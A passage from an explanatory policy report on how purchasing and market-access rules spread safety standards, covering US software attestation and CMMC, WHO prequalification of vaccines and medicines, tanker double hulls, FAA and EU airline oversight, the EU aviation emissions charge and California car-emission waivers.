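After the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which hackers reached US agencies through an infected software update, the government tried a much quicker check. A 2022 White House memo required agencies to obtain signed statements from software producers that they followed secure development practices. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* explains that a standard form was meant to let every agency assess its suppliers in the same way. The form required no laboratory testing and created no queue, but it relied mostly on producers to report honestly on themselves.

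The requirement lasted less than four years. The White House budget director withdrew it on 23 January 2026 in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), calling the process "unproven and burdensome". He also objected that it ignored insecure hardware and kept agencies from setting requirements that suited their own risks. Agencies may still use the form and may ask for a list of a program's components.

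Critics were right that nobody had proved the form's value, but nobody has proved the new policy's value either. The new policy also gives up the main advantage of a central rule, which is that a supplier can answer the same questions once for every agency. Suppliers may face more paperwork than before if agencies write different requirements, and if agencies stop asking, suppliers will have no federal requirement to apply to their other customers.

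### CMMC

The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to get stronger proof that contractors protect the sensitive but unclassified military information on their own networks. Defense contracts already required contractors and their subcontractors to protect this information, and CMMC added a way to check that they do. Companies with the least sensitive information assess themselves, many of the others need an outside assessor, and government assessors examine the most sensitive cases.

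According to the Federal Register (2025), the department proposed the programme's current rules in December 2023 and put them into effect a year later. Self-assessments became a condition of new contracts in November 2025, and outside assessments were due to be phased into contracts from 10 November 2026.

They did not start. In *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name) announced on 13 July that it was suspending that phase and reviewing the whole programme because the costs were, it said, driving innovative companies out of defence work. Byte Back (2026) reports that a companion memo told officials to remove requirements for outside and government certification from requests for bids and existing contracts.

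Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports the Small Business Administration's estimate that outside certification could cost a small firm about $593,800. A firm that makes $200,000 a year in profit from defence contracts would need almost three years' profit to pay for that. It might reasonably leave the defence market, as the firm in the earlier model does when C is larger than M. A large contractor can spread the same cost over many contracts, so a strict rule may leave the government with fewer and bigger suppliers.

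The department received more than 1,100 responses to its review, totaling over 10,000 pages. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that just over half supported the suspension, which is fairly weak support from contractors who would save money. Some companies had presumably already paid for certification and stood to lose their advantage over competitors. Firms that prepare early for a purchasing rule take a risk that firms preparing for a statute usually do not, and they may be slower to prepare next time.

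In late October the department's task force set out several short- and medium-term steps for reform, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Contractors must still meet the underlying security standard during the suspension. The department checks compliance through contractors' self-assessments and a limited number of government inspections.

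## Vaccines and medicines: pooled buying through the United Nations

A few international buyers purchase vaccines for dozens of countries at once, and they rely on the World Health Organization (WHO) to check the products through a process called prequalification. Prequalification has had far more influence than the American rules on cars and software, because many makers of cheap vaccines have no other customer of similar size. Indian companies built much of their export business on it, and Chinese vaccines could not qualify until WHO had judged China's drug regulator competent.

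WHO began assessing vaccines in 1987 for UNICEF, the UN's agency for children. It added medicines in 2001, when cheap generic HIV drugs were becoming available. Most of these drugs came from India, and many buyers did not trust Indian regulators to oversee them, according to *Should Digital Interventions for HIV Self-Testing Be Regulated*. WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026) reports that 175 vaccines and 759 medicines and drug ingredients had been prequalified by the end of 2025.

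WHO cannot license or ban a medicine. Each country decides what may be sold within its borders, but WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026) says 70% of countries have weak or inadequate systems for overseeing medicines and vaccines. Prequalification is therefore a purchasing rule that partly substitutes for a missing market access rule.

### The buyers

UNICEF buys vaccines on behalf of poorer countries. Gavi, an international vaccine fund, pays for many of them. The Global Fund pays for medicines and tests for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

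WHO (2019) published an outside assessment of the programme, requested by the health fund Unitaid, one of the programme's main donors. The assessment put donor-funded purchases of prequalified products at about $3.5 billion in 2016, including $2.1 billion for vaccines and $1 billion for medicines. UNICEF and Gavi supplied about two-thirds of all donor-funded vaccines and accepted only prequalified ones, unless none existed. The US government had a much smaller share of the car market when it wrote its safety list.

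Prequalification is less dominant in medicines than in vaccines. The Global Fund accounted for about 90% of donor purchases of tuberculosis drugs and 45% of those of HIV drugs, but it accepts approval by a strict national regulator as an alternative to prequalification. PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, relies on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Only 21% of HIV drugs by value depended on prequalification alone. For malaria and standard tuberculosis drugs the share was about 90%, because few people in rich countries have these diseases, so manufacturers have little reason to seek approval there.

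### How WHO checks a vaccine

Under the procedure in WHO (2013), a manufacturer can apply only if its vaccine is on WHO's priority list and suits the clinics that will use it, many of which have unreliable refrigeration. The manufacturer's national regulator must have licensed the vaccine, and WHO must have judged that regulator "functional". WHO's *Regulatory Agencies* explains that a functional regulator publishes its licensing requirements, inspects factories, evaluates clinical performance, checks each batch before release, uses a control laboratory and monitors vaccines in the field. Vaccines are made by biological processes and vary from batch to batch, so they still need checking after WHO's inspection.

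The manufacturer then submits a dossier on its factory, staff, production methods and clinical trials by one of three yearly deadlines. WHO normally screens the dossier within a month. Outside experts take three months to review it, and up to three more to review the manufacturer's answers to their questions.

WHO collects between 25 and 200 samples from three to five batches and sends them to independent laboratories, which usually test potency and toxicity. Unlike under the Common Criteria, manufacturers do not choose the laboratories, and WHO normally does not tell them which ones it used.

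If the dossier and tests are satisfactory, a team inspects the factory, usually within two months. The national regulator may send observers. WHO withholds its recommendation until the manufacturer has corrected any serious faults. It then informs the UN agencies and adds the vaccine to its public list. This makes the vaccine eligible for UN tenders but does not guarantee an order.

The manufacturer must report changes and safety problems for as long as the vaccine is listed, and WHO continues to test batches and inspect the factory. WHO can remove the vaccine from the list or advise buyers to suspend purchases. If the national regulator falls below WHO's standard, WHO may keep the vaccine on the list under temporary measures, but only if there is no immediate alternative and removal would endanger the world's supply.

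In June 2026 WHO (2026) published a draft revision. It would require the regulator to reach at least level 3 on WHO's four-level maturity scale and let WHO rely more on trusted regulators' reports. Inspections would normally take place every three years, and batch tests at least once a year.

A WHO official told a workshop described in *Immunization strategies to prevent malaria in pregnancy* that a standard vaccine assessment takes WHO nine months, or three if a trusted regulator has already done much of the work. These figures exclude the time manufacturers spend answering questions. For a medicine that needs a full assessment, WHO's *Prequalification Procedures and Fees* lists an application fee of $27,500 and an annual fee of $22,000. Manufacturers can ask WHO to waive the annual fee on products that earn little profit. The fees are small for a company bidding for a large UN order, and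 bringing the factory up to standard is the larger expense.

### India's vaccine makers

In 1987 all four manufacturers on WHO's vaccine list were multinationals. By 2018 the list had 40 manufacturers, about half of them from developing countries. *Emerging vaccine manufacturers are innovating for the next decade* reports that manufacturers from emerging countries supplied more than half of the doses UNICEF bought. The largest of these manufacturers is the Serum Institute of India, a private company in Pune.

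Indian companies had low costs and a huge home market, and around 2000 several Western companies were stopping production of the older, cheaper childhood vaccines. Prequalification let the Indian companies compete for UNICEF's orders. Without it, UNICEF would have had to judge each factory itself or stay with suppliers it already knew.

The new competition lowered the price of the pentavalent vaccine, which protects against five diseases including diphtheria and whooping cough. UNICEF first paid about $3.60 a dose. The price began to fall around 2008, as several manufacturers from developing countries entered the market with prequalified versions. By 2014 it had dropped by nearly half, and in 2018 one of these manufacturers offered the vaccine at $0.69 a dose.

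WHO also removed Indian products from the list. In 2010 it withdrew the pentavalent vaccine made by Shantha Biotechnics, which the French company Sanofi had recently bought, after sediment appeared in some vials. Shantha had won UN orders worth about $340 million and did not regain its listing until 2014. It would have been much harder for WHO to be this strict if other companies had not made the same vaccine.

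### China's regulator

China made most of its own vaccines, but its manufacturers could not apply for WHO prequalification until WHO judged the national regulator functional, which it did in 2011. In 2013 WHO prequalified its first Chinese vaccine, a Japanese encephalitis vaccine made by a state-owned manufacturer in Chengdu. Chinese children had been receiving this vaccine for more than twenty years, and India had bought it directly from the manufacturer. Prequalification made it eligible for purchase with UN and Gavi money.

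This spillover was unusual because a purchasing rule for vaccines led a government to improve the agency that oversees every vaccine made in the country, including those for its own children. Besides seeking access to UN orders, China needed to restore confidence at home after a bribery scandal involving drug companies, for which it executed the former head of its drug regulator in 2007. Passing the assessment did not solve every problem. In 2018 Chinese investigators found that the manufacturer Changchun Changsheng had falsified production records for its rabies vaccine and had sold substandard vaccine for infants.

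WHO assessed regulators and also trained more than 8,000 of their staff between 1997 and 2017, while the number of countries with a functional vaccine regulator rose from 36 to 61. In WHO's African region, the number rose only from zero to two. A country with no vaccine factories has less to gain from passing WHO's assessment, because the main commercial reward is the right to export.

### Quality, price and entry

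Prequalified medicines do better in laboratory tests. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* cites a 2008 survey in which 3 of 83 prequalified medicines failed to meet standards, compared with 29 of 48 others. Competent manufacturers are more likely to apply for prequalification, so some of the gap probably existed before WHO assessed the products. A buyer who wants medicines that work can still use the list, whether WHO improved the manufacturers or merely identified the good ones.

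The effect on price is harder to isolate. *Intervening in global markets to improve access to HIV/AIDS treatment* examined 12,958 donor-funded purchases of HIV drugs from 2002 to 2008 alongside WHO's treatment guidelines, its approvals and the donors' buying policies. Common HIV treatments became more than 80% cheaper between 2004 and 2008. *Global mechanisms to improve affordability of high-priced medicines*, a later review, credits the combination of the guidelines, prequalification and pooled buying. *A win-win solution?* compared the prices of prequalified generics with the discounted prices that the original manufacturers offered to poor countries, and found the generic cheaper for 27 of 30 HIV products.

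The 2019 assessment estimated the savings by multiplying the number of units sold by the fall in price since manufacturers from developing countries had entered each market. The result was $826 million to $1,074 million a year, or roughly $30 to $40 for every dollar spent on prequalification.

The assessment acknowledges that this method can attribute price falls to prequalification when they had other causes. In one of its examples, the first competitor to the best-selling HIV combination joined WHO's list on the basis of an FDA approval. In another, the price of a leading malaria drug fell a year before the first manufacturer from a developing country entered the market. The price of pneumococcal vaccine fell from about $7 a dose in 2012 to just over $4 in 2016, although only two multinationals supplied it. The assessment left that vaccine out of its total and attributed the fall partly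 to a purchase commitment led by Gavi and the World Bank. Large joint orders can evidently reduce prices without new competitors.

The evidence that prequalification let new companies into the donor market is stronger. In 2018, ten vaccine makers from the poorer developing countries had a prequalified product, and none had FDA approval for it. Of the 19 makers of finished medicines from these countries that had a prequalified product, 11 had no FDA approval. Without WHO's list, some of these companies might have sought approval from another strict regulator, but many would probably have stayed out of the donor market.

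### Effects beyond donor orders

Changes that a manufacturer makes for WHO's inspectors can also affect its other products, although Vogel expected rules about factories to spread poorly. In the 2019 assessment, manufacturers and regulators reported that companies had used the same methods and improved equipment for medicines outside the programme. Multinationals saw little change because they already met similar standards elsewhere.

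Donors and purchasing agencies knew of some manufacturers that do run other production lines to lower standards, which the assessment called gaming the system. All this evidence comes from 41 interviews, so nobody knows how common either practice is. Shared staff and equipment make a second standard awkward to maintain, but a company can avoid most of that difficulty by using a separate building for cheap local sales.

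National regulators have also adopted WHO's decisions. WHO shares its assessment and inspection reports with them in confidence, and they agree to decide on the product within 90 days. This arrangement had led to 1,712 national registrations by the end of 2025. Approval had sometimes taken two years after prequalification, but the average under the arrangement was 93 days in 2017. Only about half of the decisions met the deadline. Many countries accept prequalified vaccines with no further review. *Regulatory Aspects of Sabin Type 2 Withdrawal From Trivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine* describes this as the most common route for vaccines in public programmes. About 30% of the countries it covers bought their own vaccines, so WHO's standard also affects purchases that no donor pays for.

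### Why manufacturers complied

Pooled buying worked mainly because demand was concentrated. In the earlier model's terms, M was a large part of the business of a company making cheap childhood vaccines, and one set of improvements gave the company access to several buyers. Avoiding duplicated work has prompted at least one proposal to extend the method. *Do we need prequalification of AI as a medical device* considers extending it to medical AI.

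Separating the assessor, WHO, from the buyer, UNICEF, also helped. UNICEF needs low prices and steady deliveries, which could tempt it to overlook a problem at a cheap factory. WHO is still not fully independent, because UNICEF, Gavi and the Global Fund help pay for the department that runs prequalification, and manufacturers pay fees. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the fees introduced in 2017 would bring in about $20 million a year and cover half of the running costs. But a vaccine maker that WHO rejects cannot sell to UNICEF by finding a more lenient assessor.

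The certificate also sped up registration in other countries and reassured other customers, so W, the cost of extending the standard, was low for many companies and probably negative for some.

### Where the leverage runs out

Prequalification has worked best where donors spend money. *Registering New Drugs for Low-Income Countries* found that 86% of the 280 medicines prequalified by June 2009 were for HIV. According to a US National Academies report covered by RAPS, only about 17% of the products on WHO's essential medicines list had a prequalified supplier in late 2019. Most cancer and heart disease drugs were outside the system, although WHO has since added insulin and some cancer treatments. A manufacturer of blood pressure pills has little reason to pay for an assessment that none of its customers require.

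A patient can therefore get a reliable HIV drug from a donor-funded clinic and a useless antibiotic from a nearby shop. USP, an American organisation that sets standards for medicines, warns that countries have particular trouble securing good medicines when they move from donors' purchasing programmes to their own. Their ministries have to choose among good, bad and untested products, often with very little money.

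Slow assessment can also keep good products out. GHTC, a coalition that campaigns for new health technologies, counted 45 of 62 performance targets as met in 2023.

Recent aid cuts threaten both the buyers and the assessor. In June 2025 Gavi raised just over $9 billion of the $11.9 billion it wanted for the next five years, and in November the Global Fund raised $11.3 billion of its $18 billion target. Only some of this money buys products, and a shortfall does not reduce orders by the same percentage. But smaller orders reduce M, and a manufacturer with a low-volume product may decide that the listing is no longer worth the effort. WHO's prequalification and regulation department lost 35 experienced staff in the reorganisation that followed the cuts, though it still prequalified nine vaccines in 2025.

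WHO has always meant prequalification to be temporary and to shrink as national regulators improve. Nine African countries had reached level 3 for medicines by the end of 2025. If donor money falls faster than the other regulators improve, some countries will lose the protection of the buyers' standard before they can enforce one of their own.

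## Oil tankers and airlines: conditions on entry to ports and airports

A country can keep foreign ships out of its ports and foreign aircraft out of its airports. Governments have used this power to demand safer ships and better-supervised airlines. An American rule on oil tankers became an international rule in under two years, and American checks on foreign aviation regulators helped bring about worldwide audits. But an EU charge on the emissions of foreign flights met so much opposition that the EU suspended it on intercontinental routes before the first payment was due.

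### The American rule on double hulls

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. The ship had a single hull, so only one layer of steel separated the oil from the sea. A double-hulled tanker has a second layer inside the first, so a rock can tear the outer layer without letting oil out.

In the 1970s the United States had proposed double bottoms for tankers at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, but other countries did not agree. In 1990 Congress acted alone. The Oil Pollution Act, enacted that August, required a double hull on any tanker ordered after June 1990 to carry oil in US waters, whatever flag it flew. Older ships could keep coming until they reached an age limit, which for large single-hull tankers fell from 28 years in 1995 to 23 by 2000. The remaining single-hull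 ships had to stop coming by 2010, and ships with only a double bottom or double sides had to stop by 2015.

The Act affected many shipowners. According to the National Research Council's official review, *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), about 40% of the world's 3,300 larger tankers called at a US port each year, and more than 90% of the tank ships that called sailed under a foreign flag. The United States accounted for about 30% of all oil moved by sea, and by 1994 it was importing almost as much crude by ship as it produced at home.

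A tanker may carry oil to Texas one month and to Rotterdam the next, using the same hull for both. Someone ordering a ship in 1991 expected to use it for at least twenty years and could not know which routes would pay best. The National Research Council estimated that a double hull added 9–17% to the cost of building a tanker and 5–13% to the cost of running it. An owner could avoid this expense only by giving up almost a third of the trade for the life of the ship, and a single-hulled ship would probably have been harder to sell.

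Replacing the whole single-hull fleet would cost about $30 billion more over twenty years than building and running another single-hull fleet. That came to 10 cents per barrel carried, or 0.5–1% of the delivered price of oil, an increase customers would hardly notice.

An owner whose existing fleet included both kinds of tanker could send the double hulls to America and the single hulls elsewhere, which is like making a separate version of a product for the American market. The law also allowed single-hull tankers, until 2015, to unload at an offshore terminal 18 miles from Louisiana or transfer their oil to smaller vessels at sea. About 30% of imported crude already arrived in these ways. The National Research Council judged that this exemption, combined with an international rule that let some ships sail until they were 30 years old, had "virtually nullified" the American age limits for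 the largest tankers.

### How it became a world rule

The United States proposed a double-hull requirement to IMO in November 1990. In March 1992, IMO adopted a rule that covered tankers ordered from 6 July 1993 and required owners to convert or retire existing ones by the age of 30. Other governments had good reasons to agree, because owners were already ordering double hulls for the American trade, and any country without a similar rule could expect to receive the old ships that the United States turned away.

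The two rules differed in the tanker designs they allowed. As the Oil & Gas Journal's *IMO Group Approves Enhanced Design Rules for Tankers* (1992) reported, IMO also accepted "mid-deck" tankers and other designs that gave equal protection, despite American reservations. A mid-deck tanker has double sides and a horizontal deck through its cargo tanks. If the bottom tears, the pressure of the sea holds most of the oil in. The United States still refused this design a decade later, according to Marine Link, a shipping news service. Owners who wanted to use American ports therefore had to order double hulls, even though the IMO rule allowed alternatives.

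Requiring double hulls specifically also let some poor designs through. More than half of the double-hulled tankers below 160,000 tonnes had cargo tanks that ran the full width of the ship, which the rules of the time allowed. The National Research Council calculated that these ships would spill about twice as much oil in an accident as double-hulled tankers with divided tanks, and some could become unstable while loading.

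### Europe speeds up the phase-out

Double hulls rose from 4% of the world's tankers in 1990 to 10% in 1994, and by the end of 2002 they made up about half the fleet. Europe's worst spills in these years came from the old ships that remained. After the Erika broke up off Brittany in December 1999, the European Commission wanted to ban the oldest type of single-hull tanker at 23 years, and altogether from 2005, according to its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002). It wanted to phase out the next type by 2010, in line with the American law. The EU and IMO agreed on the later dates of 2007 and 2015, and allowed the oldest type to sail until it was 26 to 30 years old.

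In November 2002 the Prestige sank off Spain with 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil on board. It was 26 years old, as the Erika had been. The EU then went back to the Commission's earlier dates. It also banned single-hull tankers from carrying heavy oil to or from its ports from 21 October 2003, according to the European Parliament's *Double hull or equivalent design requirements for oil tankers*.

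IMO's secretary-general, William O'Neil, objected to the EU's measures. He argued that an international industry needs rules that apply everywhere, and that IMO had already agreed to hold a special meeting on the subject that December, according to Marine Link's *EU Single-Hull Phase-Out Elicits IMO Scorn* (2003). The European Parliament says that IMO adopted amendments at the meeting based on the EU's measures, with some exceptions for heavy oil. Under another exception, described in IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers*, the country where a ship is registered may let it sail past 2010 if it passes a structural inspection. EU ports handled about 28% of the tanker trade, close to the American share in 1990.

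The EU needed the IMO's agreement more than these figures suggest. The Prestige had loaded in Russia and Latvia, neither of which was then in the EU, and was taking its cargo to Asia, so a rule on entry to EU ports could not reliably have kept it away from the Spanish coast.

### How much the hulls achieved

Spills had been falling long before double hulls were common. *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025*, from ITOPF, a spill-response organisation funded by the shipping industry, records 358 spills of at least 7 tonnes in the 1990s, 181 in the 2000s and 63 in the 2010s. Of the large spills since 1970, 51% happened in the 1970s, when almost every tanker had a single hull.

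American waters had no tanker or barge spill of more than a million gallons between 1991 and 1995, the first period of that length without one since records began in 1973. The National Research Council said double hulls could not be the reason, because the Act forced no ship into retirement until 1995. It gave more credit to tougher port inspections, checks by the oil companies that hired the ships, and owners' fear of the cost of an accident. It expected double hulls to help later, and calculated that a fully double-hulled fleet would have four-fifths fewer spills from collisions and groundings and lose two-thirds less oil in those accidents. Collisions and groundings had caused about 70% of past spillage, so total spillage would fall by a little under half.

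Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, tried to separate the effect of double hulls from that of the Act's other provisions. They modelled spills in US waters from 1976 to 2004, allowing for the amount of oil carried, the number and size of tankers and the price of oil. Using their main model, they estimated that spills of more than 10,000 gallons were about 63% lower in the years after the Act, before counting any effect of double hulls. They attribute this to its other provisions, such as unlimited liability for gross negligence. The growing share of double hulls had a further effect in three of their four models, but not in the one that used quarterly data on the larger spills. Their method cannot separate the Act's effect from that of anything else that changed in 1991, including whatever oil companies did on their own after seeing what the Exxon Valdez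 spill cost the ship's owner.

Double hulls seem to limit the damage once an accident happens. In Coast Guard records from 2001 to 2008, they reduced the average spill by 62% in tanker accidents and 20% in barge accidents.

The part of the Act that spread around the world may therefore not have been the part that did the most good. Other countries kept their own international system of limited liability for spills. American liability applies only to oil spilled in American waters, so a captain can take extra care near Texas and less elsewhere, whereas a tanker has the same hull wherever it sails.

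### Judging the regulator instead of the airline

In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. The next year the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing a program to deal with unsafe foreign airlines, which it launched in August 1992. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* explains that the FAA assesses whether an airline's home government supervises aviation to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, and does not inspect the airline itself.

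A small team, including inspectors and a lawyer, usually spends a week with the foreign regulator. Its checklist covers eight areas, including the country's aviation laws, the training of its inspectors and whether they get safety problems fixed. A country that fails in any area goes into Category 2. Its airlines may keep their existing US flights but can't add any. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that US airlines must also immediately stop code-sharing with them (selling seats on a partner's flights as their own).

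The FAA assesses a country's aviation regulator, which makes it much harder for airlines to keep a separate, higher standard for flights to the United States. If the FAA inspected only the aircraft that flew to Miami, an airline could send its best ones there and use the others at home, but it can't arrange for a good regulator on only one route. India's experience resembles that of China's vaccine regulator. India's cabinet approved 75 more aviation inspectors, who also supervise domestic flights, in January 2014, days before the FAA downgraded the country. India regained Category 1 in April 2015.

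The programme caused resentment. In the 1990s, according to FlightGlobal, the FAA had put 34 countries below its top category, 25 of them in Latin America and the Caribbean. A downgrade froze the American flights of Costa Rica's national airline just as US airlines were gaining unlimited access to Costa Rica. The FAA may have been right about Costa Rican supervision, but the downgrade still benefited American airlines.

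ICAO had written the standards but had no routine way to check who followed them. The FAA's findings made this embarrassing, and many governments preferred an international auditor to an American one. ICAO offered voluntary assessments from 1996 and began compulsory audits of all its members in 1999. The FAA can now use reliable information from other bodies instead of making its own visit.

### The EU's list of banned airlines

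European governments used to decide separately which airlines to keep out. Switzerland barred an Egyptian charter company, Flash Airlines, in 2002, but the company kept flying to France. In January 2004 one of its aircraft crashed into the Red Sea, killing 148 people, most of them French tourists. Pierobon (2016) includes this among several crashes that led the EU to pass a law in 2005 creating a common list of banned airlines.

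The EU first published its list of banned airlines in March 2006. By November 2009, it banned every airline from 15 countries and five individual airlines from other countries (Werfelman, 2010, *Checking the List*). In July 2026, the list included 154 airlines, and the EU considered the regulators of 16 countries inadequate (Wood, 2026, *What airlines are on the EU blacklist and what is means*). Membership changes more than these totals suggest. For instance, the EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007 and removed the last of them from the list in 2018.

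The EU's method leaves airlines more room than the American one to run a separate version of their service for Europe. A banned airline may still serve Europe with aircraft and crews leased from an approved airline, and the European Commission notes that these aircraft can carry the banned airline's branding. From 2010 the EU admitted only two aircraft from Air Koryo, the North Korean airline. But the list also includes airlines that never fly to Europe, as a warning to travellers, so an airline can lose customers on routes that the EU does not control.

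Most of the claims about safety come from the agencies that run the two programmes. The FAA reports "tangible improvements" in supervision around the world, and an official quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation credited the programme with raising standards in more than 100 countries. The Commission, in its own review, called the EU list "a success story from every angle". None of these claims is based on a comparison between countries under pressure and similar countries that were not, and flying became safer almost everywhere in this period as airlines bought aircraft with better warning systems.

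There is better evidence that a downgrade does economic harm. *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia* reports that earlier research had found damage to the aviation sector, and it estimates the wider cost of the FAA's 2019 downgrade by comparing changes over time between affected and unaffected groups. That cost is difficult to isolate because the pandemic grounded most of the world's airliners only months later. Even a high cost would explain only why governments respond to a downgrade, not whether passengers end up safer.

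### The charge on foreign flights' emissions

The EU had prompted IMO to act in 2003 by acting first, and it tried something similar with ICAO over climate change. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had left emissions from international flights to ICAO, which had not agreed on any binding limit. In 2008 the EU adopted a directive to bring aviation into its emissions trading system from January 2012. Airlines would need one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted by any flight to or from an EU airport. In the directive, the EU offered to exempt incoming flights from countries that took equivalent measures.

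The cost to airlines was small. A long return flight emits very roughly a tonne of CO2 per passenger, and an allowance to emit one tonne cost about €7 in 2012. An airline that bought every allowance would have needed to add about €7 to the fare, and the EU was giving most of the allowances away.

Foreign governments objected mainly because the charge covered the entire journey. US airlines calculated that on a flight from San Francisco to London, 29% of the emissions occurred in US airspace, 37% in Canada's, 25% over the high seas and 9% in Europe's. They took their case to the EU's highest court and lost in December 2011. The court held that an aircraft that lands at an EU airport comes under EU authority, and that the EU could take account of what happened earlier in the flight.

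Winning in court did not help the EU much. In February 2012 China forbade its airlines to join the EU's emissions trading scheme without government permission, and Airbus's parent company soon complained that China was holding up orders for dozens of aircraft. India told its airlines not to hand over their emissions data. Twenty-three countries, including China, India, Russia, Japan and the United States, signed a declaration in Moscow that listed possible reprisals, such as extra charges on European airlines. The US Congress passed a law that let the transport secretary forbid American airlines to comply.

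Airbus and several large European airlines then wrote to their own governments to warn about lost business. These exporters lobbied against the rule at home because foreign governments had punished them for it, whereas Vogel expected exporters that already met a strict rule to press for it abroad.

In November 2012 the Commission proposed a one-year suspension for flights between Europe and the rest of the world, to give ICAO time to reach an agreement. Flights within Europe stayed in the system. The EU has repeatedly renewed the exemption, and a 2023 law extended it to the end of 2026.

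ICAO adopted a global scheme in 2016, perhaps sooner than it would have without the EU's threat to charge foreign airlines for their emissions. The scheme is much weaker than the EU's, which set a cap slightly below average emissions from 2004 to 2006 and would have charged airlines for some of the emissions under it. ICAO's scheme requires airlines only to offset growth above a later baseline, by buying credits from projects such as forest protection. Airlines owed nothing for 2021 to 2023 because the pandemic had kept traffic down. Countries can stay out until 2027, and China, India, Russia and Brazil chose to do so.

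### Why two rules spread and one did not

The difference probably has more to do with what the members of each industry's UN agency had already agreed. Having an agency cannot explain it, because shipping and aviation both already had one. Countries that the FAA downgraded had accepted ICAO's safety standards on paper and could hardly object to them. IMO had no double-hull rule in 1990, but it had been regulating tanker design since the 1970s. ICAO's members had no agreed limit on emissions, and rich and poor countries disagreed about who should pay for one.

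Spills and crashes also do visible harm to people in the country that sets the rule, but nobody can identify the damage from one flight's carbon dioxide, and opponents could describe the charge as a tax.

Whether companies had an alternative to entry does less to distinguish the two cases, because airlines needed European airports just as tanker owners needed American ports. But a government can forbid its companies to comply with another government's conditions, which leaves them no way to operate that satisfies both laws. To enforce its rule, the EU would have had to fine or ban Chinese airlines, and China could have fined or banned European airlines in return.

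The three rules also differed in how far they reached beyond the border. The double-hull rule applied to ships that entered American waters, and its effect on other routes came from shipowners' own choices. The FAA assessed how foreign governments oversaw their airlines, but only against standards those governments had accepted. The EU charged airlines for emissions outside its own airspace, such as those over Canada. An AI law that governs the model on sale is closer to the tanker rule, while one that governs how a developer trains its models in another country is closer to the emissions charge. The EU's AI Act, which does some of both, has also met foreign pressure.

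The balance of power may explain as much as any of these factors. The FAA dealt with countries one at a time, and its early downgrades mostly affected small economies that could do little to retaliate. The EU's charge applied to Chinese, Indian, Russian and US airlines from the same day.

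## Car emissions, chemicals and personal data: rules on sale in California and the EU

Supporters of the California effect and the Brussels effect usually first cite California's limits on car exhaust and EU laws on chemicals, electronics and personal data. These are all market access rules set by large, rich markets, so they should fit the theory well. Electronics fit it best, because parts makers removed lead from products for the whole world. But carmakers often built a separate version for California, and most American websites that strengthened their privacy promises in 2018 promised more to Europeans than to Americans.

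### California's waiver

Since 1967, US federal law has barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but California alone can get a waiver because it had begun to regulate exhaust before the federal government did and had very bad smog. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) explains that Congress told EPA to grant the waiver unless the evidence supports one of three findings: that California was arbitrary in judging its standards to be at least as protective overall as the federal ones, that the state has no compelling need for them, or that carmakers could not meet them in the time allowed.

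Other states cannot write their own standards, but since 1977 they have been able to copy California's. A state that does so must copy them exactly and give carmakers two years' notice. Congress later barred states from enforcing the copied standards in a way that forces carmakers to build a "third vehicle", different from both the federal and the Californian ones. Californians buy roughly one in nine new cars sold in the United States, and the states that have copied at least some of California's car rules bring the share to more than a third. In the earlier model, each state that copies the rules raises M, the profit at stake, and lowers W, because fewer sales remain outside the rules.

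Even so, carmakers for years sold "California" and "49-state" versions of the same model, with different emission equipment. Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects*, points out that Vogel claimed only that California's rules gave carmakers a reason to lobby for similar rules in other states, not that the rules alone changed the cars sold there. In the late 1990s, carmakers agreed to sell cleaner cars across the country, partly to stop more north-eastern states from adopting California's full set of rules, which included a quota for electric cars.

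### The catalytic converter

A catalytic converter turns pollutants in a car's exhaust into less harmful gases. Federal law was the main reason converters spread within the United States, although people often cite them as a Californian export. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required cuts of about 90% in the main pollutants by the middle of the decade. Carmakers said they could not meet the deadline, and in 1973 the EPA gave them an extra year. It set interim limits for 1975 that were stricter in California, so that the industry could introduce converters in one state first. General Motors put them in nearly all its 1975 cars anyway. Converters let its engineers tune engines for better fuel economy, just after the oil crisis had made petrol expensive, so W may well have been negative.

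Japan based its own limits on the American law, and by 1978 they were among the strictest in the world. One reason was that Japanese carmakers sold heavily in the United States and needed the technology anyway. Dirty air in Japanese cities was also a reason.

Europe took much longer to adopt catalytic converters. Volvo sold cars with an advanced converter in California from the 1977 model year, and German companies also fitted converters for American customers, but very few cars sold in Europe had one before the mid-1980s. Lead ruins a converter, and most European filling stations sold only leaded petrol, so selling the American versions in Europe would have required a change of fuel too.

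Vogel attributes Europe's eventual change to lobbying. Germany wanted strict limits because its forests seemed to be dying, and German makers of large cars could accept them because they already built cars for America. French and Italian companies resisted because they sold more small cars, in which a converter made up a larger share of the price. The European Community set limits that in practice required converters in all new cars from 1993, 18 years after they appeared in General Motors' 1975 models. Carmakers could evidently afford to build separate versions for that long.

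### How Congress took waivers away

California needs a federal waiver to enforce its own car emissions standards. EPA withdrew part of a waiver in 2019 and restored it in 2022. In February 2025 it sought a more permanent change by relabelling three waivers as "rules" and sending them to Congress. Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025) explains that the Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel recent agency rules by a simple majority. Most bills, by contrast, need 60 votes in the Senate. The Act also bars an agency from reissuing substantially the same rule unless a new law authorizes it.

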